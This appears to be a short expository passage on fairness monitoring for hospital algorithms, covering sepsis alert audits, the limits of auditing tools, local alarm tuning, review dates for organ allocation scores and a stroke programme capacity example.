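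What a hospital should monitor depends on which mistake does the most harm. For sepsis alerts, for example, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, recommend comparing missed cases between groups, because delay can kill a patient while a false alarm mostly wastes time. They also tested an auditing system on artificial data with known disparities. The system could give the same clean result when there was no disparity, when it had checked the wrong features, or when the group was too small. An alarm tuned on one set of patients was also unreliable on another. A hospital should therefore publish how large a gap its checks could detect in each group, and tune its alarms on its own patients.

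For a language model, the hospital would supply the same document as instructions and test whether the model follows them, since it may not apply a weight stated in the document.

The review date matters because the best policy can change even when people's values don't. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of US organ scores, criticises them for being largely static and hard to update as clinical needs change. If a grant raised the number of places in the stroke programme from 250 to 850, everyone at 10 per cent risk or above could have one, and the clinic would no longer need to weigh old patients against young ones.
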